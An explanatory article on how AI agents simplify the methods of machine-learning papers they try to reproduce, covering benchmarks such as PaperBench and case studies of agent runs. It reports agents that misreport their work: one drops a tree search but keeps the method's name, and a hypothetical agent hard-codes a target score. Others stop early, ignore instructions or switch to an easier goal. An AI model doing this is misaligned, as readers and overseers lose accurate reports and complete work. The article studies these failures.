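# When AI agents reproduce machine-learning papers with a simpler method than the one published

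## What counts as reproducing a published method, and what counts as simplifying it?

Replicating a machine-learning paper means rebuilding the published method and rerunning the experiments to see whether the results hold. Researchers have done this by hand for years, and now they also use AI agents, which are language models that write and run code in a loop. An agent given a paper without the authors' code often produces something simpler than the published method, perhaps with a smaller network or without one of the training stages. Code that omits, shrinks or replaces part of the published method is a simplified reimplementation. People also simplify when they replicate papers, and some simplifications do no harm. Whether a simplification does harm depends on what the method consists of and what its authors claimed for it.

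### The parts of a method

A machine-learning method consists of many design decisions. The architecture is the kinds of layers in the network, how many there are, and how they connect. The training objective, or loss, is the quantity that training reduces, and it often adds up several terms that each encourage a different behaviour. Many methods train in stages, for instance on a large amount of unlabelled text and then on a small set of labelled examples. The method also includes the choice of data and how it is cleaned and split into a training set and a held-out test set. Evaluation involves choosing the metric, the test examples and the number of random seeds. A seed sets the chance elements of a run, such as the network's starting weights, so runs with different seeds get slightly different scores.

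These decisions extend to small implementation details. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate twenty papers from scratch, and a grader marks each replication against a rubric of weighted requirements written for that paper. One requirement, for a reinforcement-learning paper, covers the part of the network that reads in rewards. The code must rescale each reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, so that every reward falls into one of 32 bins. An agent that fed in the raw rewards would have working code, but it would be using a different method.

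A score of 92% means little without other scores to compare it with. Authors therefore run baselines, which are existing methods run for comparison, and ablations, which are runs of their own method with one part removed to show how much it contributes. For the comparison to be fair, a baseline needs the same data and a comparable amount of tuning (the search for good settings, such as how large a step the network takes at each update). Human authors do not always provide this. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from metric learning, in which researchers train networks to place similar items close together. Authors in that field had compared their new ideas with older methods while also switching to newer layers and optimisers, and the gains looked larger than the ideas alone could account for.

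### Rerunning code and rebuilding from the paper

Researchers use the terms for repeating an experiment inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, calls a result reproducible when a different team gets it with the same experimental setup, and replicable when a different team gets it with a different setup. One of the definitions in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) is nearly the reverse, reserving "replicability" for regenerating results from the authors' own code and data. According to *Stability is Stable* (2023), the Association has revised its definitions to bring them closer to those of the US National Academies.

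Rerunning released code means getting a paper's result by running the code its authors published. Replication from the paper means rebuilding the method and its experiments without that code.

Rerunning a paper's code and rebuilding its method from the text check different things. A rerun inherits every decision in the code, including undocumented ones and mistakes, so it will probably produce the same number, which may be wrong again, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) points out. Someone working from the paper has to make each decision again, and the text seldom settles them all. This lack of details needed to rebuild a method is called underspecification. It makes replication hard for people as well as agents. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without using the original code and reproduced 162, according to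 *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

Some tasks fall between reproduction and replication. Salunkhe's team sorts papers by what was released with them, and its middle group has code and data but no trained weights, so the agent has to do the training itself. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) creates intermediate tasks by removing some functions from a paper's working code and asking an agent to rewrite them from the paper's description. Success falls quickly as more functions are removed. Most simplification happens towards the replication end of the range because the agent writes more of the code there, though an agent with the complete code can still cut corners, for example by scoring only a tenth of the test set.

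### What the agent does

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads its instructions and the paper, then issues a command, for example to write a file or start a training run. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, executes the command and returns the output, and the model issues its next command. The scaffold also supplies the tools, instructions, memory and limits. In PaperBench, the main scaffold gave the model a command shell, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a file reader, and the loop ran until the model chose to stop or twelve hours had passed. The scaffold also deleted older messages whenever the conversation neared the maximum length the model could take in, so a passage of the paper that the agent read early on can no longer be in the model's input.

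An agent makes hundreds of small decisions over such a run, and each can look reasonable at the time. For example, it might halve the network because it doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, or postpone a training stage that has crashed twice and never return to it. This step-by-step departure from the specified method towards a simpler one is called implementation drift.

People who test agents like replication because they know the target result in advance. In open-ended research, nobody can look up the right answer. Benchmarks built from data-science competitions do have a score to aim at, but, as Salunkhe and colleagues observe, the agent picks its own method, so a simple method that scores well is a good answer. A published paper fixes both the procedure and the result. The drawback is that the agent can usually see the target too, because the paper reports it.

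### One invented paper, six changes

Take an invented paper whose authors present a program that sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It is a twelve-layer network that trains in two stages. In stage one it learns to fill in blanked-out words in two million unlabelled reviews, and in stage two it learns to classify from 50,000 labelled ones. It scores 92% on held-out reviews, averaged over five seeds. The baseline, an older classifier that the authors tuned with care, scores 88%, and an ablation of the new method without stage one scores 87%. The authors claim that a deep network which first learns from unlabelled reviews beats the best existing classifier. Now an agent with one GPU and a day to spend sets out to replicate this. (Its scores are invented as well.)

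An agent might run stage one on 200,000 reviews instead of two million and use one seed instead of five, while keeping all twelve layers, both stages and the tuned baseline. This is a scale-down, which keeps every part of the method but uses less data, fewer steps or seeds, or a smaller base model (the ready-made network some methods build on). Suppose the method now scores 90% against the baseline's 88%. This result supports the claim, but the test is weaker than the original, and a two-point lead from a single seed could be luck. Semmelrock and colleagues separate outcome reproducibility, where the new result has to be the same or adequately similar, from interpretation reproducibility, where only the conclusion has to hold. A scale-down can reproduce the conclusion without reproducing the number. Salunkhe's team applies the same idea in its benchmark, where the target for each paper is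 the cheapest reported configuration that still supports the paper's central claim.

Cutting the network from twelve layers to two simplifies the method, because depth is part of what the authors proposed. If the two-layer version scores 86%, nobody can tell whether learning from unlabelled reviews doesn't help or the network is too small to benefit from it. If the authors had instead claimed that two-stage training helps networks of any depth, a six-layer run would count as a scaled-down reproduction. Whether an edit counts as simplification depends on the claim being tested, so a grader cannot classify it from the code alone.

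The agent may leave out stage one because it uses most of the computing time. Stage one is then an omitted component, meaning a part of the method, such as a loss term or a training stage, that the code leaves out. The agent has run the paper's own ablation under the name of the full method, and it should expect about 87%. It might still reach 92% by tuning hard on the labelled reviews, but that match would not show whether the unlabelled reviews help.

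Sometimes an agent implements the new method in full but not the method it is compared against. Rebuilding and tuning the older classifier is tedious, so the agent may instead run a textbook logistic regression on word counts, at default settings, and label it "baseline". This is a baseline stand-in, a weaker or more generic method in place of the one the paper used. The stand-in scores 79%, which widens the new method's lead from four points to thirteen and makes the replication look even more successful than the original.

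Or the download of the reviews fails, and the agent writes a script that generates its own, labelling sentences with "great" as favourable and sentences with "awful" as unfavourable. Every classifier scores close to 100% on such data, including the old one, so the comparison can no longer show that the published method is worse. Synthetic data like this is fine for checking that the code runs from end to end, but using it in place of the real reviews removes the difficulty that the method was meant to overcome.

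Last, the agent may type 92% into its results table, or hard-code it in the script that draws the plot. Strictly, this isn't simplification, because there is no experiment left to simplify. It belongs with the other cases because a reader who looks only at the final table can't tell it from an honest success.

An ordinary bug is different from a simplification. An agent that writes both stages of a two-stage method but gets a sign wrong in the loss has still attempted the whole method. Graders who record only that a requirement failed will count this bug the same way as an omitted stage, so published failure rates are a poor guide to how often agents simplify.

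### Testing the claim and disclosing the change

Every such change can be judged by whether the code still tests the authors' claim and whether the agent disclosed the change in its report. Either can be true without the other. A scale-down that the agent discloses is ordinary, sound work, because the reader knows that the 90% came from a tenth of the unlabelled data and can judge it accordingly. Without that disclosure, the same run still tests the claim, but a reader who compares 90% with the published 92% may conclude that the authors exaggerated. If the agent drops stage one and says so, the result is an incomplete replication but a usable ablation.

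An agent that drops stage one and presents the result as the paper's method has made an undisclosed simplification. This misleads readers most when the score matches the published one, because they then have no reason to check the code. The simplification need not be deliberate. The agent may have lost track of the missing stage or never understood that the method included it, but its report is misleading either way.

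There is some dispute about how much a matching number proves. Starace and colleagues hold that "matching results replicates the paper by definition", and they grade the code and its execution separately mainly to give partial credit. That is defensible if it means all the results, because an agent that matched the invented example's 92%, the baseline's 88% and the ablation's 87% could hardly have done so without building the method. A single headline figure is much easier to match by accident. By default, Salunkhe's team accepts a measured value within 5% of the published one. For a published 92%, that includes anything down to 87.4%, so the old baseline's 88% would count as a match for the new method. The team foresaw this, so when the published claim is a comparison, they ignore closeness and check only whether the method beat the baseline under the same protocol and whether the agent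 really ran that baseline.

An agent discloses what it did in its self-report, a statement of what it built, ran and achieved. The report's checker is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades the agent's work, or an auditor, which traces each result back to the run's logs. The auditor in Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark treats the self-report as a set of unverified claims. One of its rules separates whether the agent reproduced a result from whether it disclosed what it did. Authors sometimes publish a file of results with their code, and an agent can read the score from that file without running the experiment. If the agent says it did so, the run can earn at most 4 points out of 10, below the 8 that count as a reproduction, but the auditor raises no charge of cheating. If the agent presents the number as its own measurement, the run scores zero.

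## How much of a method do agents build when they have only the paper?

The most detailed answer comes from PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025. It covers twenty papers chosen for talks or spotlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, and together the rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, each graded pass or fail. The team excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or newly collected human data.

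### The task and its three kinds of requirement

The agent receives the paper, a short list of clarifications from its authors, one GPU and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models. It does not see the rubric. It may browse the web but not open the authors' repository or anyone else's replication. The team searched the logs of its 646 runs for forbidden addresses and gave a zero to the ten that used them.

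CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives agents the paper's released code, with the method already built, and tests whether they can reproduce the results by running it.

In PaperBench, the agent submits a folder of code with a script called `reproduce.sh`, which has to run every experiment. After the agent stops, the benchmark's operators copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there. A result counts only if this run produces it, so a number that the agent typed into a results file earns no credit.

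The requirements come in three types. A code requirement is met if the source code contains a correct implementation of some part. An execution requirement is met if the script ran a given experiment, and a result requirement is met if the outcome agrees with the paper. For example, one of the twenty papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget when its developers update it. An execution requirement for that paper is that the script has evaluated the forecasting method with one term removed, on every model and dataset in a particular table. The matching result requirement is that removing the term lowers the average score in every case.

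The grader is an LLM judge that agrees fairly well with human experts. For a result requirement, it sees the script, its log and the files the script produced, but not the rest of the source code. A number hard-coded in a file that the script calls could therefore pass as a result, though the agent would fail the code requirements if the judge noticed.

Of the 8,316 requirements, 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and 566 results. These counts poorly reflect how much each category matters for the score, because the requirements have different weights.

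### How an omitted part changes the score

A rubric is a tree. Its outermost requirements, the leaves, each score 1 or 0. Every requirement above them scores the weighted average of those directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where s is a lower requirement's score and w its weight. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score for that paper, and the headline figure is the average over all papers. The team set the weights by hand according to how important each item is, regardless of how hard it is to build.

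The invented review classifier can again serve as an example, this time with a small rubric. Three code requirements have weight 1 each: the network has twelve layers, stage one learns from unlabelled reviews, and stage two learns from labelled ones. One result requirement, that the method reaches about 92%, has weight 3. An agent leaves out stage one and gets 87%. It fails the stage-one and result requirements and passes the other two, so it scores 2/6, or 33%. If the grader looks only at code, the same submission scores 2/3, or 67%.

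Under the same rubric, an agent that wrote all three parts correctly but whose script crashed would get 3/6, or 50%, and 100% on code alone. An agent that left out stage one but reached 92% by tuning hard on the labelled reviews would get 5/6, or 83%, the highest full score of the three. PaperBench's real rubrics make it harder to score well this way, since they also include comparisons and ablations, as in the forecasting paper.

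The score also depends on how the tree groups the requirements. Suppose the three code requirements sit together under a heading of weight 1, next to the result at weight 3. The heading scores 2/3, so the agent that skipped stage one and got 87% scores (2/3)/4, or 17%, which is half its earlier score for the same omission. The number of missing parts therefore can't be worked out from a replication score, and two papers' scores are only loosely comparable.

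### What the first agents built

In the main experiment, six models each attempted all twenty papers three times, with at most twelve hours per attempt. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four scored 6.0% or less.

Starace and colleagues also ran a second scaffold that took away the agent's ability to end its run and prompted it to do one step at a time. Splitting the scores by type of requirement shows where agents lost their points:

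| Who did the work | Code (%) | Execution (%) | Results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made to continue | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, free to stop | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, made to continue | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Human experts, best of three attempts, three papers only | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

PaperBench's code column comes closest to measuring how much of a method an agent built. Even o1 at its best wrote correct code for only 43% of the rubric requirements, by weight. But the rubrics cover every experiment in the paper, so an agent that built the main method faithfully and never got to the later experiments would lose points for those. PaperBench does not break the missing 57% down into parts the agent never started, wrote incorrectly or simplified.

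The human experts were eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning, and they could use AI assistants. On three papers, the best of their three attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. Counting only the best attempt somewhat overstates how well the humans did. In the first hours o1 was ahead, but its score had mostly levelled off after one hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

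Even the experts scored only 8.9% on matching results. This suggests that a reproduction can score low on results without simplifying the method, since two days may not be enough to build everything and get the numbers to agree. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the papers' original code to score 100%, because they found that such code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

A single score can also be misleading because attempts varied widely. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at a paper on estimating the parameters of simulations, all with the same scaffold.

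### Agents that stopped early

Agents left out some parts of methods because they stopped too soon. Starace and colleagues read a sample of the logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently ended its run well before the limit. The agents either declared the replication complete or reported a problem they could not solve. When they ended a task on purpose, most said they had been told to produce a partial reproduction. In trial runs, some models did not try to read the whole paper, which alone could make them miss a training stage described only in an appendix.

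The operators allowed each agent's `reproduce.sh` twelve hours on the fresh machine, but the scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. Few of the papers' experiments could finish in 5.5 minutes, so most scripts probably crashed early or ran something much smaller than the paper describes. The average does not show how many crashed.

Making agents keep working raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%. It lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%, and the team suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They thought Claude might do better under a scaffold that kept the old prompts and only prevented it from stopping.

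Nearly all of o1's improvement was in code, where its score more than doubled, while its execution score stayed about the same. It reached 24.4% on the whole benchmark while still matching almost none of the papers' results, and extending the time limit to 36 hours raised its score only to 26.0%.

### Later scores, mostly for code alone

A twelve-hour attempt by o1 at the full benchmark cost about $400 per paper, and grading cost another $66. To cut these costs, the team released PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version that grades only the code requirements and never runs the script. Grading this version costs about $10 per paper, and o1 scored 43.4% on it.

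Code-Dev scores are a weak guide to scores on the full benchmark. For o1, the two correlated at r = 0.48, so differences in the code score account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. The fitted line was full score = 0.45 × code score + 0.05, which means a code score ten points higher went with a full score about four and a half points higher on average. Starace and colleagues recommended Code-Dev only as a preliminary and noisy indication of performance.

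Researchers have adopted it anyway. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 among others, graded only code because of the cost. It also made the agents keep working on the grounds that they tend to stop early, though that reason may simply be carried over from the 2025 results. Its judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the five that Starace's team tried.

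The highest published scores come from scaffolds built to turn papers into code. *ReproAgent* (2026) lists Code-Dev scores of 45.1% for PaperCoder, the system from Seo and colleagues' *Paper2Code*, 73.5% for DeepCode, and 73.7% for ReproAgent itself, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taken at face value, these scores mean the best system now writes about three quarters of the code the rubrics require, roughly the level of the human experts in 2025, though the experts worked on only three of the papers.

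The gain since 2025 is about 38 points on code requirements, smaller than the 53.9 points in ReproAgent's comparison. ReproAgent compares 73.7% with the 19.8% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored under the original scaffold. The 73.7% covers only code requirements, but the 19.8% is an average over the full benchmark, which also grades execution and results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on code requirements alone. The gain comes from a newer model as well as a better scaffold.

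Some of the method may also come from memory. The original code for almost all twenty papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have memorized it in training. Such a model can write the correct twelve-layer network without working it out from the paper, even if the website is blocked during the run.

OpenAI's later PaperBench scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on ten of the twenty papers, those that needed less than 10 GB of outside data, with one attempt per paper and no web browsing. The model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model. By July 2026, OpenAI had stopped listing PaperBench among its tests of whether models can speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks, and adds that some existing tests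 had scores near the maximum or contained problems that no model could have solved. It gives two other tests as examples, so the change is not evidence that agents had mastered PaperBench.

### Fidelity and performance as separate scores

ReproduceBench, a smaller benchmark than PaperBench, scores faithful code and matching results separately, while PaperBench combines them into one number. To build it, Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOREPRODUCE*, chose 13 papers from different areas of AI and, for each, wrote and ran a working implementation by hand. The agent's target is the performance they measured, so it isn't held to published results that nobody can reach. The agent gets the paper, an instruction that names the dataset and the metric, and ready-made code for preparing any unusual data.

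Zhao and colleagues score each attempt on five measures, ranging from how closely the code's structure follows the method to how well the code performs when run. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) applies several of these to a larger set of papers. Its raters score the code from 1 to 10 on fidelity to the method, agreement with the paper's experimental settings, and completeness. Its main measure, the performance gap, compares the performance of the agent's code with that of the official code, and counts the performance of code that does not run as zero.

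For the invented classifier, the performance gap alone would favour the less faithful reproduction. The agent that skipped stage one and reached 92% through tuning has no gap, but a rater who checks for the missing stage should lower its fidelity score. The agent that kept both stages and all twelve layers but used a tenth of the unlabelled reviews has a gap of two points and a high fidelity score.

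The measure's marks from 1 to 10 are coarser than PaperBench's hundreds of requirements per paper, and depend more on what a rater happens to notice. *What Papers Don't Tell You* also criticises ReproduceBench for covering few areas and having only 13 papers, some old enough that models may have seen their code. Its own test set has 40 papers, all released after 2025, but covers only recommendation systems, time series and learning on graphs.

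Zhao and colleagues' own system also uses more than the paper. It picks three related papers from the reference list, preferring methods that the paper compares itself against, and collects their public code as examples. This probably makes the agent less likely to substitute a stand-in for a baseline, because it has the real baseline's code. The system scored 49.6% on Code-Dev, according to ReproAgent's list.

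Zhao and colleagues criticise *Paper2Code* for rebuilding what the paper describes without considering whether the code runs. PaperCoder's 45.1% on Code-Dev doesn't show whether its code runs, because Code-Dev does not run it.

### Whole runs in 2026

Newer agents do run the code they write. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) sets 93 tasks from several sciences, including materials science and the design of radio-frequency filters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models it tested, averaged 59.08%, with 72.72% for modelling, 69.35% for execution and 52.76% for validation. In 2025, PaperBench recorded much lower scores for execution than for writing code. The gap is much smaller in *PAPERBENCHX*, although the tasks and rubrics differ too much to compare the scores directly. Agents still have difficulty reproducing a paper's key results and showing enough work for someone to verify them.

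Agents earned partial credit but rarely completed a full reproduction. GPT-6 Astra passed the benchmark's 90% mark for a full reproduction on 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). Across all the models tested, the average score was 49.26% and the average rate of full reproduction was 8.60%. Average scores ranged by subject from 34.05% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84.32% on computational materials science.

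The pattern is stronger in physics. The best agent in *PRBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%. The agents did well at understanding the method and following instructions, but much worse at writing correct code. Most scored below 20% on reproducing the papers' data, and none completed any task from reading the paper to obtaining the right numbers. An agent may therefore describe a method accurately without having built it, which matters for anyone who judges a replication by the agent's explanation.

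*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports the most optimistic result for machine learning itself. It gives ordinary coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, a written workflow to follow. The agent must record the results it has to reproduce, its reconstruction of the method, its assumptions, every run, and the evidence for each comparison with the paper. It can mark a result as matched only after the workflow's checks pass, and its closing message does not count as evidence. All twelve runs met the workflow's definition of complete.

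That is a much better record than any of the benchmarks report, but the standard is different. PaperBench grades against a rubric that the agent never sees, whereas these runs are complete relative to the targets recorded in their own workspace. Checking against those targets should catch an agent that reports a number it never measured, but an agent that measured the number on a simpler method is harder to catch unless the targets include the parts of the method as well as its results.

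## How does a faithful plan turn into a simpler method during a run?

To find out when and why an agent departed from its plan, someone has to compare the plan with the agent's log and the code it produced. Benchmarks that grade only the finished code cannot show this. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) made that comparison for four research projects they gave to AI agents.

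The projects were new research, not replications. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro combined two published papers into an idea, turned the idea into hypotheses and wrote a step-by-step plan. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote the code and ran it on Modal, a service that rents out computing time. The agent had to rebuild methods from the earlier papers to carry out each plan, so the plan served the same purpose as the paper in a replication.

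Trehan and Chopra list implementation drift as a main failure mode in the three projects that failed, but not in the fourth, which led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. That project was mostly data analysis, and they had picked it because it looked feasible, so the agent probably had fewer reasons to simplify.

### A tree search becomes an actor-critic

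One failed project concerned world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen after each action. Its plan combined two published methods. STORM is a world model in which the same action can have different outcomes by chance. Differentiable tree search looks ahead through branching sequences of actions to choose one, and training can trace an error in the final decision back through the search to correct the world model.

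The existing tree search assumes that each action has one outcome. On slippery ice beside a pit, such a planner may average over the possible slips and choose a path too close to the edge. A planner that searched through STORM's uncertain predictions could account for the small chance of falling in. For this to work, the search and the world model had to learn together.

Two outside researchers thought the idea was worthwhile but warned that it would take a lot of compute and be hard to build. It was still recommended at the planning stage for a six-hour run on one GPU.

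The coding agent ran into errors from the start. In its log, it traced one to its own "simplified logic" for updating the world model's internal state, which was mathematically wrong and produced matrices of mismatched shapes. So the agent had already simplified one piece of the method, at least in passing.

The next problem was speed. The agent had written a planner that handled one state at a time, but its training loop passed in a batch. This caused an indexing error and multiplied the planner's work by the batch size. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps. At that rate the full run would have taken more than 100 hours, and Modal's time limits kept cutting it off.

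The agent then dropped the tree search and rewrote the training script as an actor-critic, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. In the log, the agent described the change as an improvement that kept the project's "core 'joint optimization' idea while being vastly more efficient". In a second version of the message, which Trehan and Chopra print in their main text, it also called the new approach simpler and in line with cutting-edge research on world models.

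The agent's description was partly accurate. The new script kept some joint training, and an actor-critic takes less compute than a tree search. But the plan was to test a search that learns together with a world model, and the new script had no such search, so the agent had defined the core of the project as the part it kept.

The agent could have fixed the batching, cut the number of training steps, or made the search shallower. The plan had set the search depth at 50,000, which Trehan and Chopra consider a computational burden with no scientific value. Any of these changes would have kept the search in the method. They might not have been enough, because the run had to become at least 17 times faster to fit into six hours. If they weren't, the agent could have reported that the plan didn't fit its budget.

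The project kept the name "Stochastic-DTS" after the rewrite. A separate Gemini agent, whose job was to compare the output with the hypothesis, called the name a misnomer. It judged the rewrite pragmatic and technically sound, but a significant deviation that the write-up should disclose.

Building the method faithfully would probably not have fixed the experiment. The agent tested on FrozenLake, a small grid-world about crossing ice without falling into holes. Both the new method and the baseline avoided every fall, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them. The agent also ran it with only one seed.

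### A baseline that never worked

The second world-model project needed a working copy of Dreamer, a world model from 2020 that learns partly by reconstructing its input images and comparing them with the originals pixel by pixel. The plan was to replace the pixel comparison with one made by a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, so that the reconstruction would have to preserve the features that model detects in the image. The original Dreamer would serve as the baseline.

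Dreamer's original code uses TensorFlow, a neural-network library. The agent's instructions mentioned modern machine-learning practices, and the agent rewrote the whole baseline in PyTorch, another such library. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to a bias towards what is common in the model's training data. An engineer might have read the instructions the same way, so the switch is weak evidence of bias.

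The rewrite caused several faults. The part of the network that reconstructs images had to output 64 by 64 pixels, but the agent's first version produced 31 by 31 and its second 79 by 79. The agent then switched to a different way of enlarging images. The PyTorch version also failed on continuous-control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where an action is a force of any size rather than a choice from a short list.

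A worse fault was that the code passed zeros to the network in place of the task's rewards, so the critic, which predicts future reward, had nothing to learn from. The actor's training became unstable, the plots showed zeros, and the evaluation scores were meaningless. Elsewhere, the agent had inserted a command that stopped the new loss from influencing the image-reconstruction network. Someone checking the code would have found the loss there, even though the method ran as if the agent had left it out.

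The evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity as low. The baseline scored 95% below established results, so any comparison with it was worthless.

Trehan and Chopra summarise this case as a single error that led the agent to simplify progressively when it should have looked for the root cause, but the problems they describe in detail are mostly bugs. The zero rewards may have begun as a placeholder, though Trehan and Chopra do not say so. The change in how the network enlarged images was a repair that gave the right size. The case is therefore weaker evidence of drift than the tree search, where the log records when the agent chose a simpler method.

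The plan was also at fault. It specified training on a fixed set of recordings of a player acting at random, but Dreamer has to learn online, collecting new experience as it improves. Even an agent that followed the plan exactly would have produced a poor baseline.

### What set off the changes

Trehan and Chopra mention several conditions under which their agents drifted. The logs record what happened before and after each change, but the cause is usually an inference. They identified the patterns by reading, without counting them or running controlled comparisons, and four projects are too few to establish how common each trigger is.

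The best evidence is for **timeouts**. In the tree-search run, the rewrite came right after the agent hit the time limit, and the agent gave efficiency as its reason. Trehan and Chopra interpret this as the agent treating a long running time as an error in the code, to be fixed by writing different code. They say this happened often in long training runs, but they describe only this case in detail.

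A limit doesn't always have this effect. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from published papers, without the methods or findings, and compared the agents' conclusions with the published ones. One question was whether language models improve their answers by reviewing them, and the agent could make at most 300 calls to each model. The agent's report mentions a pilot with 50 questions from each of three datasets, which exceeded the limit. The agent cut the sample to 30 questions per dataset, which took 270 calls for an initial answer and two rounds of review. It kept all the datasets and rounds and disclosed the sample size. In replication terms, this is a scale-down. It may have helped that the agent knew the limit in advance and could calculate how many calls its plan needed, while a timeout interrupts code that the agent has already written.

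**Output limits** are a plausible trigger, but the evidence for them is thinner. In the third failed project, about teaching players of the cooperative card game Hanabi to coordinate with strangers, Trehan and Chopra told the agent to write the complete implementation in one Python file. In two separate runs it wrote a reduced version instead. In the files, it described one version as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation" of the plan (MVP means minimum viable product) and the other as a short reference prototype that would not play Hanabi well.

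Trehan and Chopra blame the pressure to fit everything into one file. But neither note mentions length, and they did not run the same project with several files for comparison. The agent may instead have taken a request for one file as a request for a prototype.

**Failed dependencies** are software libraries that will not install or run. The Hanabi agent kept returning to an old version of the game that its developers no longer maintain. It switched to another library when told to, but as soon as an unrelated error appeared, it blamed the new library and went back to the old one. This loop is clear in the logs, but they contain no evidence that it made the method simpler. Its direct result was a failed run.

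The same loop is also an example of **defaulting to familiar code**. The agent had instructions to search for the latest version of each library but skipped the search. It used an outdated Modal command although the current documentation was in its instructions. In the successful project, it loaded a set of harmful prompts in the usual two-column format and at first ignored a separate field that held each prompt's context, which left out part of the experiment's input.

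These are direct observations of an agent overriding its instructions. Trehan and Chopra say this is presumably because the model falls back on patterns it memorised in training. That would also fit the move to an actor-critic, a very common design, but the need for speed is enough to explain that choice.

**Lost context** means that earlier decisions no longer shape what the agent does. As the runs went on, the coding agent chose training settings without consulting the plan and called its own functions with the wrong arguments. Trehan and Chopra saw this most often when the agent was building baselines, where arbitrary settings make the comparison unfair. The agent could have looked up the right settings, which were still in the project folder. The logs cannot show whether it had forgotten the files or did not bother to open them.

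### Stopping early with most of the budget left

Longer runs give agents more opportunity to forget their instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model credit and a separate GPU allowance. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The papers' authors then graded what it wrote.

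The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. Each answer had to be a full conference paper.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including debugging GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, but neither paper was close to being accepted.

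Kirgis and colleagues studied agents that had no published method to follow, so the departures they found were from instructions and from the agents' own plans. The personality agent budgeted 42 hours to explore three methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, mostly on small tests, with 110 hours left. It then changed the goal, arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

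Neither agent was short of resources. The personality agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. According to the logs, the agents often checked their remaining budgets. Since they left so much unused, time limits and costs can't explain every switch to an easier task. Kirgis and colleagues conjecture that models learn from human writing how long work takes and so misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour. In the TabPFN run, the switch followed a series of disappointing results.

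Kirgis and colleagues use the term "instruction drift" for a growing failure to follow explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the page limit. Each agent had one paid credit for an outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. The agents acknowledged the rules on how long to explore and later ignored them. This example is less clear than the others because the rules let a second agent end the exploration early if it judged that enough had been done.

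Kirgis's team attributes the change to instructions getting lost when the scaffold compresses a long conversation. But a bug forced the scaffold to reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personality run, discarding accumulated context each time. Despite having more resets, the TabPFN run did not fail in different ways or produce a noticeably worse paper. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since there were only two runs, on different questions.

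The team also repeated the TabPFN project with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, under a scaffold that made the agent reread its instructions on every turn. The agent still ran experiments too small to settle anything, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices, so forgetting the instructions can't be the whole cause of these faults.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to test hypotheses and began to scale up a promising one only when little was left. Both agents ran small experiments, but Opus 4.8 still had money to spare, while GPT-5.6 Sol had spent too much too early. A reader who saw only the finished papers could not tell these causes apart.

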